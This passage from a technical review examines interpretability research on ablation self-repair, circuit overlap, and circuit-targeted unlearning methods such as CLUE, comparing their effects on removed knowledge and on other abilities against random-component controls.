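On the indirect object task, this ranking distinguished the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. As a control, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Ablating these sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups were evidently responding to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

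The eight top-ranked heads also compensated for the loss of the name movers. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held these eight heads at their original outputs, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The evidence that the method finds the right heads to ablate is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared ablating the name movers and the method's eight top-ranked heads with ablating the name movers and the known backups. They call the match close, but the right name's lead differed by 0.99 logits, not much less than the 1.24 logits for eight random heads. The match was better on the model's full set of predictions. In tests on other mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

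### Was the compensation there before the ablation?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model can show self-repair without responding to damage. Some components, which they call counterweights, already push against the behaviour in the unedited model, in proportion to the signal from earlier components. Ablating the source of that signal also removes their opposition.

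The example from the start of the section, with a head that contributes 0.5 logits, fits either account:

| | Head | Other component | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup, before ablation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight, before ablation | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Counterweight, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output falls by 0.2 logits in both cases, so the self-repair is 0.3 logits in each. With a backup, 0.3 logits of the behaviour survive, and the backup has to be cut too. With a counterweight, none of the behaviour survives, and cutting the counterweight would have no effect here. If the edit had only weakened the head, cutting the counterweight would make the behaviour stronger.

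To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues had four chat models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to different strengths, or doses, written λ. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line:

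contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of zero, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had negative slopes, which makes them counterweights by the paper's definition. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on suddenly would not produce this pattern. These counts don't show how common counterweights are in whole models, because the researchers picked components whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "lie".

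The usual kinds of ablation give different doses. If m is the average of a neuron's values on the two matching statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its normal value, then forcing the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Take a made-up neuron with a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
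| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Resample from the true statement | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from the false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Mean ablation removes the signal in this example. Zero ablation produces a "false" signal three times as strong as normal, regardless of the statement. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on the sample drawn. Even mean ablation is neutral only on average. In the experiments, the size of its dose reached 5.1 on some statements because the neuron's two values were close together. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed may therefore have come from uncontrolled doses.

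A self-repair figure doesn't show how much of the behaviour is left, so a tester should measure the behaviour in the edited model. The figure also depends on the ablation method, so figures from zero and mean ablation aren't directly comparable.

Backups may still exist. Ahmad and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit, where seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. A negative slope shows that a head contributes more to the behaviour as the signal weakens, not that it opposed the behaviour to begin with. One of the seven, head 10.0, is a name mover. Another, head 10.2, had almost no effect in the intact model by Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements but helped once the name movers were gone, so for the purpose of removing the behaviour it is a backup, whatever its slope. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that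 their results don't rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

### Checking an ablation result

A behaviour can also seem to survive because the experiment was faulty. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an example in existing code for GPT-2 Small. The code set part of the attention layer's output to zero, but the layer had already mixed its heads together by that point, so the edit removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a task that involves copying a sequence of four words, the faulty scores for the heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two sets of top five heads did not overlap.

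The choice of measure can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. It got 0% on an arithmetic task, so its accuracy could not fall. Instead of accuracy, Huang used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can show changes in both cases.

Huang then chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half, against 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers:

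| Heads ablated | Average fall in log-probability |
| --- | --- |
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

A fall of 0.412 makes the right answer about a third less probable. No control set produced as large a fall, so the selected heads matter. But these figures are averages over heads ablated one at a time, so the experiment would miss a pair of heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

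The results also don't show that the heads in GPT-2 Small are specific to copying. Ablating them hurt copying by 0.139 more than it hurt arithmetic, compared with 0.011 for random heads, but this could be chance (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The smaller DistilGPT2 showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). In GPT-2 Small, some of the damage to copying may be general damage to the model.

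## What other abilities are damaged when a circuit is edited?

Editing a circuit can damage any ability that relies on the same components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, tried to limit this damage by identifying the components that only the unwanted behaviour needs. Their edit brought a model's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks close to guessing, and its score on the one task they trained it to keep went up, but its average score on other tasks fell from 62% to 46%.

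### Why edits spill over

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect object task in GPT-2 Medium with a seemingly unrelated task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. The circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads (78%), probably because both tasks involve picking one word from several candidates and copying it. Ablating the shared heads to stop the model from naming people would therefore probably stop it from naming colours too. However, in GPT-2 Small, the circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has essentially no heads in common with the indirect object circuit.

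Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much ablating one task's circuit harms performance on other tasks. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the attention heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. With circuits from EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, a related scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points.

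On most tasks, ablating the circuits did more harm than ablating an equally large random set of components with the same mix of heads and MLPs. So a random control can show that components are important without showing that they are specific to one behaviour. Testing for specificity requires a different control, such as another behaviour's circuit.

Much of the overlap comes from MLPs, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. A whole MLP is large and has many uses. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single MLP neurons instead, ablating a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did. But typically only about 4% of the neurons that ranked highly on a given example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. Editing neurons may therefore spare other abilities but miss much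 of what produces the behaviour on new prompts.

### Sorting components with a logic solver

CLUE treats the overlap between circuits as a logic problem. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find two circuits.** Run Edge Pruning on the forget set to get a forget circuit, and on the retain set to get a retain circuit. Search in both directions, so that each component's inputs can get an AND or OR label.
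2. **Translate them into logic.** Give each component a variable, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "change". The circuits become conditions on these variables. Add two more conditions: the forget circuit's output must be 0 and the retain circuit's output must be 1.
3. **Solve.** A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet every condition at once, sorts the components. Those with a value of 0 are forget components and those with a value of 1 are retain components. If neither value works, the component is in conflict. The solver looks for the solution with the fewest conflicts.
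4. **Train in two stages.** Train the forget components for one pass through the data, using only the forget loss (PO, which teaches the model to refuse). Then train the conflict components for five passes, using the forget and retain losses together. Freeze everything else.

The "neurons" that Chen and colleagues sort are much larger than single neurons. Each may be an MLP, or the query, key or value weights of an attention head.

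Suppose the forget circuit's output, F, is X OR Y. The solver needs this as a set of clauses, each of which is a list of alternatives where at least one must be true:

(X or Y or not F) and (not X or F) and (not Y or F)

F has to be 0, so the last two clauses force both X and Y to be 0. Now suppose the retain circuit's output, R, is Y AND Z:

(not Y or not Z or R) and (Y or not R) and (Z or not R)

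R has to be 1, which forces both Y and Z to be 1. So X must go, Z must stay, and Y is in conflict because it would have to be 0 and 1 at once.

The result changes if the forget circuit needs both of its inputs:

| Forget output | Retain output | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X OR Y | Y AND Z | forget | conflict | retain |
| X AND Y | Y AND Z | forget | retain | retain |
| X AND Y | X OR Y | forget (or retain) | retain (or forget) | – |

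In the second row, both circuits use Y, but removing X alone is enough, so Y can stay. A shared component therefore doesn't always create a conflict. In the third row, either X or Y can be removed as long as the other stays. The logic gives no reason to prefer one, but removing X might do more harm to a third ability that neither circuit covers.

For ADDER relations, where each input makes its own contribution, CLUE requires all inputs to be removed from the forget circuit and all inputs to be kept in the retain circuit. A component that is an ADDER input in both circuits will therefore tend to have conflicting requirements.

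The two goals can be compatible even when there is a conflict in the logic. Training, unlike ablation, can change just part of what a component writes, and the second training stage relies on this.

### What CLUE removed and what it damaged

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In the results below, the forget set is the cybersecurity part of WMDP and the retained task is Winogrande. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word or gap in a sentence refers to. "Forgetting" is 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP questions.

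Gradient ascent, NPO and PO train all the weights. The other methods first choose which weights to change, using activation patching (MEMIT), gradients (PCGU, DEPN and WAGLE) or circuits (CLUE).

| Method | Weights changed | Forgetting | Retained task | Unrelated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 0.445 | 0.729 | 0.624 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.658 | 0.254 | 0.332 |
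| NPO | 100% | 0.663 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| PO | 100% | 0.685 | 0.567 | 0.368 |
| MEMIT | 76% | 0.669 | 0.662 | 0.384 |
| PCGU | 87% | 0.672 | 0.654 | 0.382 |
| DEPN | 79% | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.431 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.702 | 0.860 | 0.442 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.697 | 0.992 | 0.458 |

The WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses would get about 25% right and score 0.75 on forgetting. CLUE lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 30.3%, removing about 83% of the model's advantage over guessing. WAGLE did slightly better on this measure, so CLUE's main advantage must be in what it preserves.

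The retained-task column makes that advantage look much larger than it is. Removing knowledge about cyberattacks shouldn't make a model better at Winogrande, yet accuracy rose from 72.9% to 99.2%. The obvious reason is that the second stage trained the model on Winogrande for five passes. Chen and colleagues' detailed results support this, since the same edited model scored only 61.0% on Winogrande with standard evaluation software, where guessing would give 50%. The model seems to have learned the format of the training examples rather than the skill.

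The average on unrelated tasks is a better measure of side effects because the training objective doesn't directly protect most of those abilities. CLUE lowered this average by 16.6 points, from 62.4% to 45.8%. Every other method in the table did worse, though WAGLE was only 1.6 points behind. Across all twelve combinations of forget set and retained task, CLUE lowered the average by 12.5 to 23.6 points.

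Even this average slightly understates the damage. It includes Winogrande among its twelve scores, and without Winogrande CLUE's result falls to 44.4%. Guessing would also score 25% to 50% on most of the tasks, so the edit destroyed a larger share of the model's real ability than the raw percentages suggest.

Using a single narrow retain task is probably part of the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested retain sets of one to ten tasks, drawn from a pool of twelve. As the number of tasks grew, average performance on unrelated tasks rose, but forgetting weakened because more components were in conflict. They needed seven tasks to match the average they got by using MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as the retain set.

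Restricting the second stage of training to the conflict components helps preserve other abilities. When Chen and colleagues let that stage train all the weights instead, with sentiment classification as the retained task, the score on that task fell from 91.0% to 64.6%, and the average on unrelated tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.5%. CLUE also beat the other localisation methods when all of them changed the same share of the weights, so its lead doesn't come only from changing fewer weights. However, the experiments include no random control.

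### How much of the model is in conflict?

These are the shares of Zephyr's components that CLUE labelled "forget" or "conflict" for the cybersecurity questions:

| Retained task | Forget | Conflict | Conflict as a share of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande | 15.7% | 32.3% | 67% |
| Sentiment classification | 3.7% | 44.2% | 92% |
| Textual entailment | 5.0% | 43.1% | 90% |
| Boolean logic | 3.9% | 44.1% | 92% |

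The two labels add up to about 48% in every row, so CLUE changes nearly half of the components whatever the retained task is. The choice of task only affects how many components get each label. Most of the changed components are in conflict, even when the retained task is as simple as evaluating "(True AND True) OR False".

It seems more plausible that the components are too coarse, as Li and Subramani found, than that Boolean logic and knowledge of cyberattacks are really so hard to separate. Nearly all the MLPs contain conflict components. The shares for WMDP's biosecurity questions are also almost identical to those for cybersecurity (15.6% and 32.3% with Winogrande). Both forget circuits may consist largely of general components that the model uses for any technical question.

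Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis after training. With Boolean logic as the retained task, the conflict share had fallen from 44.1% to 16.3%. They take this as evidence that training separated the two circuits. But circuit discovery looks for whatever reproduces a model's current outputs, and the edited model had learned to refuse, so the new "forget circuit" may partly be a circuit for refusing. CLUE also keeps its original masks throughout training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and some of them later raised stronger doubts about it.

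In one comparison, denser circuits, which keep more of the model's edges, reproduced its outputs more faithfully, and editing them removed more of the target knowledge. This may be because sparse circuits leave out backup routes, but a denser circuit also gives the training more weights to change, which could improve forgetting by itself. The comparison didn't cover unrelated abilities.

Keeping more edges in the circuit may not help indefinitely. Slides for a conference talk by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, also titled *CLUE*, report the best performance at a sparsity of 0.7. The paper defines sparsity in two opposite ways, so this could mean keeping either 30% or 70% of the edges. Either is far more than the 0.2% that ACDC kept in its circuit for completing dates.

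### Training components that both circuits need

*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) removes user data from language models that recommend films and books. It finds a forget circuit and a retain circuit, then treats every component that appears in both as shared, without the logic step. It trains each component that is in only one circuit on that circuit's loss. For shared components, it checks whether the two gradients conflict, meaning that a step that improves one loss would worsen the other. If they do, it subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other.

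For example, a component with two weights might have a retain gradient of (2, 0) and a forget gradient of (−1, 1). Training moves the weights against the gradient. The plain average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5). A step using this average improves the retain loss but leaves the forget loss unchanged, because the effects of changing the two weights cancel out. After the subtraction, the gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 1). A step using this new average improves the retain loss by as much as before and also improves the forget loss. But if the gradients were exact opposites, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any small step that improved one loss would worsen the other. The subtraction would then leave nothing, and the component would not change.

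On GoodReads, a dataset of book ratings, a GPT-2 model edited this way predicted users' preferences with 70.6% accuracy. Retraining without the deleted data gave 70.9% but took 15,800 seconds, compared with 600 for the edit. The method also did better than gradient subtraction without circuits, which suggests that sorting the components helps. The experiments measured only recommendation quality, so they don't show whether the edit damaged the model's other abilities.

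### Does sharing cause the damage?

Some knowledge may be hard to remove cleanly for reasons unrelated to shared components. To test whether shared components themselves make clean removal harder, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026).

They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, then applied special training rules:

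- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- A random 10% of the other articles run with the reserved parts switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All remaining articles train the whole model as usual.

The six models followed these rules for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The longer a model followed them, the more its final-layer activations for biology differed from those for other subjects, on all three measures tested. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the experiment in effect compares a more entangled group of models with a less entangled one.

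Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with three unlearning methods, which used no information about the reserved parts. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, giving the most weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU steers the activations for biology text in random directions. They compared results at equal forgetting, once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes the typical biology token about a third less probable.

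| Method | Damage to retained text in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times | higher on average, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear pattern |

The neighbouring subjects were medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning objectives did nothing to protect.

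This is good evidence that sharing makes side effects worse, since only the models differed. The size of the effect is less certain, because each setting has only one trained model and the error ranges for weight divergence overlap on the retained text. RMU also did so little damage to any model that a fourfold difference is tiny in absolute terms.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special rules may change more than entanglement. The rules probably also affect localisation, because they push biology knowledge into a small set of weights. The damage may therefore have been reduced because biology was easier to separate or because it was stored in fewer places, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

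### Where should testers look for side effects?

Damage is usually worst on material closely related to what is being removed. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 sets of 50 passages for a model to forget. When they used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about different topics. Two gentler methods, including NPO, raised perplexity by at most 65% on the forgotten passages, and again raised it less on the same topic and least on different topics.

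An edit that forgets more will usually damage more, so Su and colleagues divide one by the other:

damage ratio = log(perplexity after / before, on the test text) / log(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means the test text is unharmed, and 1 means it is harmed as much as the target. The averages above give ratios of about 0.81 for texts on the same topic and 0.54 for texts on different topics. In the same setting, a statistical model that used only the texts, before any unlearning, explained 82% of the variation in this ratio on topics absent from its training data. Testers could use such a model to identify the abilities most at risk from an edit.

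However, perplexity may not reflect which questions a model can still answer. On multiple-choice questions about the same passages, accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 for others on the same topic and 2.9 for those on different topics.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) examined a model from which RMU had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%. But when they asked it harmless open-ended questions about nearby subjects, 45.7% of its answers got the lowest possible rating, compared with none of the original model's. Answers with that rating were usually incomplete or gibberish.

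They also report a much higher figure, 98.7%, for questions on broader topics. They got these questions by training a second model to write ones that the edited model would answer badly, then keeping the ones that worked, so 98.7% isn't a normal failure rate. The 45.7% figure is more informative about ordinary use because its questions came from keywords in the forget set and didn't depend on how the edited model performed.

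Ko and colleagues saw the same inflated retain scores as in the CLUE experiments when they tested three other unlearning methods. TruthfulQA scores rose after the edit, probably because TruthfulQA was the retain set, but between 32% and 75% of answers about nearby subjects got the lowest rating. Chen and colleagues tested CLUE's side effects almost entirely with benchmarks, so their tests could easily miss similar gaps in harmless subjects close to cyberattacks, such as network administration.

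Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning didn't solve the problem. After each of three rounds, the search found new questions on which at least 87% of answers got the lowest rating. Fine-tuning the edited model on the failed questions did restore its answers about nearby subjects, but it also brought back harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one training objective and to 90% with another.

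## Does it matter that the edit targets the circuit rather than random parts?

Training only a circuit usually damages a model less than training all its weights, but this may not be because the edit targets the circuit. Any edit that freezes most of the model leaves fewer ways to damage it. To measure what targeting the circuit adds, researchers need to compare the edit with one that trains randomly chosen parts of the model.

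The choice of parts clearly matters for ablation. In Huang's copying experiment, ablating one of the selected heads did about 14 times as much damage as ablating a random head. The choice matters much less for edits that train weights, and in several controlled experiments it made no difference.

### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

ROME is a method that rewrites a single fact by changing the output weights of one MLP. Its designers chose the layer to edit with causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

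1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but restore the saved MLP outputs for one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

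Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best in the layers that tracing picks out. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each one with a false answer. They repeated this at nine layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

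rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The correlation between the score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from poor edits in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets, so the high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

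Inserting a false fact is also different from removing a true one. The researchers tested four other editing goals, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative for "fact forcing", in which the edited model must give the true answer to a noised prompt. This task is nearly the same as tracing, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

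The structure of a transformer makes this less surprising. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". An edit to layer 20 can subtract 4 on the same prompts, leaving the final score the same as if layer 5 had added nothing. But layer 5 still contains the fact, which matters if someone later tries to recover it.

### Unlearning when the location is known

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran a similar test for removal. They worked with the "value vectors" of MLPs, which are the output weights of single neurons. An MLP's output is

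m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is a neuron's value vector and mᵢ is how active the neuron is on this input.

The researchers first compared three existing localisation methods with random selection. Each method chose 10% of the value vectors, and the researchers then used NPO to train only those vectors so that the model would forget a tenth of the *TOFU* authors. Unlearning methods can look better or worse depending on when training stops, so the researchers used two measures that account for this. One is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting over all of training. The other is how well the model has forgotten when its general performance has dropped to 95% of its starting value. Higher is better for both, so −14 is better than −16.

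| Value vectors trained | Area: Llama-3.1-8B | Area: OLMo-2-7B | Forgetting: Llama-3.1-8B | Forgetting: OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random selection did better in every comparison, although some margins were tiny. The test may be slightly unfair to WAGLE and MemFlex, because Lee and colleagues adapted them to choose value vectors. WAGLE normally selects individual weights, and MemFlex normally selects LoRA modules.

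Perhaps these methods just look in the wrong place. To rule this out, the researchers built models in which they knew the right place:

1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set only. Perfect unlearning would give this model back.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set. Everything the model learns from the forget set is then due to changes in these vectors.
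3. Unlearn the forget set by training either the same vectors (the "oracle") or a different random 10%.

They did this with four unlearning methods, two models and the same two measures, which gives 16 comparisons. The oracle did better in nine and the random vectors in seven. No difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). With five runs per setting, the tests would have detected a large advantage but could have missed a small one.

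Ordinary unlearning losses depend only on the model's final output, so training with them might not take advantage of a good location. The researchers therefore also trained the vectors to reproduce every MLP output of the model from step 1. The random vectors could do this about as well as the oracle.

For example, suppose learning the forget set changed v₁ by (1, 0), and neuron 1 has an activity of 2 on the relevant prompts. The MLP's output then shifts by (2, 0). If neuron 2 has an activity of 4 on those prompts, changing v₂ by (−0.5, 0) cancels the shift. The two changes don't cancel on prompts where only one of the neurons is active, but a layer has thousands of neurons, so training has many ways to spread the correction and keep such errors small.

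This result is compatible with the evidence that shared components make side effects worse. Wybitul and colleagues separate the question of where a model stores knowledge from the question of how much structure that knowledge shares with the model's other knowledge. Lee and colleagues varied only which weights the unlearning could change.

Their experiment has two important limits. Fine-tuning put the knowledge into a small region, whereas knowledge from ordinary training may be spread more widely. The measures also test only the edited model's outputs, so they can't show whether the edit erased the knowledge or cancelled its effect elsewhere in the model.

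### Circuits that move during training

Neither of these studies used circuits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did, and in *Navigating by Old Maps* they propose a reason why targeting circuits might fail. A discovery method finds the circuit as it is before training, but training can move the behaviour to other parts of the model, including parts that the mask has frozen. Several of these researchers had also developed CLUE, which relies on the assumption they question here.

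They followed circuits through training with three measures:

- **Circuit distance** is how much the importance of each edge changes, added up over all edges. If one edge falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the distance is 1.0 before scaling.
- **Circuit stability** is how similarly two random samples of the task's data rank the edges in the same model. A low value suggests that the model has not settled on one way of doing the task.
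- **Circuit conflict** uses the logic from CLUE. It combines the conditions for the target task's circuit with those for the retained task's circuit, and counts the smallest number of conditions that clash.

The main experiments aimed to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task while preserving their performance on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Training all the weights changed the circuits substantially, even when the training set contained only questions that the model already answered correctly.

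Attention changed more than the MLPs did. The first two tasks in the table are "skills" (continuing a repeated pattern and reversing a list), and the last two involve recalling facts. All the figures are for Mistral-7B.

| Task | Distance: attention | Distance: MLPs | Stability: attention | Stability: MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
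| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that MLPs change less because they have far more parameters, which makes the knowledge in them more entrenched. Skills depend mainly on attention, so the circuits for skills should go out of date sooner. The circuit for induction included 75% of the attention components and 6% of the MLP components, compared with 37% and 56% for zsRE.

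The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The distance formula adds up changes over edges without dividing by the number of edges, and a model has many more attention heads than MLPs. If the reported figures follow the formula, some of the gap may just reflect the larger number of heads. The stability scores don't have this problem, and they also favour MLPs.

Repeated searches can also return different edges, which would produce a distance above zero even without training. The paper doesn't report this baseline distance, so it is hard to know how much of the measured distance is real movement. Some of it probably is, because the distance increased with the number of other tasks the model had to preserve. For attention on the induction task, it rose from 1.43 with no other tasks to 1.85 with ten.

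### How much does targeting the circuit add?

The next experiment compared training all weights ("free"), only the 800 most important components ("circuit"), and only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. On arithmetic, both restricted versions were more accurate than free training and had less conflict between tasks, but the circuit and random versions did not differ substantially.

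Most of these tests tried to improve a skill, but two involved unlearning. One removed hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio), and the other removed induction, the ability to continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". "Forgetting" is 1 minus accuracy on the removed task, and "retained" is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Removed task | Training | Forgetting | Retained | Circuit conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
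| WMDP-Bio | Free | 0.685 | 0.467 | 1,055 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1,242 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1,091 |
| Induction | Free | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1,233 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1,153 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1,129 |

Training the circuit instead of random components improved forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 points on WMDP-Bio, and by 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively on induction. Compared with free training, training random components produced about 60% of the forgetting gain that training the circuit did on WMDP-Bio, and 96% on induction.

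This pattern fits the theory that a circuit is a better guide when it consists mostly of MLPs. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one task of each kind and the margins are small. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and call the spread narrow, but they report "representative" results without giving the spread for each figure. On WMDP-Bio, targeting the circuit also protected the other task less well than free training, which had the highest retained score.

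If the mask is too small to include the parts that training needs, a larger one should help. For the arithmetic task, the researchers varied the circuit from 500 to 4,000 components and reported the best results at 3,000 to 3,500. That is nearly 80% of the components, so the edit is no longer small or precise. The benefit was also slight. Across all sizes, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with the circuit and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random components.

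They also trained the whole model without a mask, searched the trained model for a circuit, and used that circuit as the mask instead of the original one. On arithmetic, this clearly improved performance on both the target task and the retained one. The result supports the idea that the original mask was out of date, but the method is impractical because it requires the full training run that localisation was meant to replace. They didn't try it on unlearning, where the circuit found after training may partly be a circuit for refusing, as with CLUE.

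### What protects the rest of the model?

Seth and colleagues used their CircuitKIT software to run a similar comparison on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 of the questions, updating either the 30% of the model that a discovery method ranked highest, a random 30%, or the whole model. They measured accuracy on 300 other questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Before training, the model had an accuracy of 0.413 and a perplexity of 11.05.

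| Discovery method | Circuit: accuracy | Circuit: perplexity | Random: accuracy | Random: perplexity | All weights: accuracy | All weights: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBCircuit | 0.697 | 12.1 | 0.667 | 11.7 | 0.677 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 0.670 | 12.0 | 0.663 | 13.9 | 0.663 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 0.653 | 14.1 | 0.657 | 13.8 | 0.683 | 22.0 |

Targeting a circuit instead of random parts improved accuracy by at most 3 points, about one standard error for a score on 300 questions. Across two models and eight ways of ranking the parts, the average difference between the chosen parts and random ones was −0.001. Perplexity rose less with either mask than with full training, and neither mask was consistently better. Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing 70% of the model protected its general ability, regardless of which parts were frozen.

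The task was to improve a skill, so the result may not carry over to removal. Gradient ascent has no natural end point, unlike training on correct answers, so a bad choice of weights could do more harm. The mask was also large, covering 30% of the model, and random selection might do worse with a much smaller one. Each setting had only one training run.

In the same paper, the choice of parts mattered far more when the researchers deleted parts instead of training them. Pruning the 30% of the model that IBCircuit ranked as least important preserved 98.6% of its accuracy on BoolQ, while pruning a random 30% preserved 51.9%. Deleting a part the task needs does lasting damage, but training can usually succeed with whichever weights it is allowed to change.

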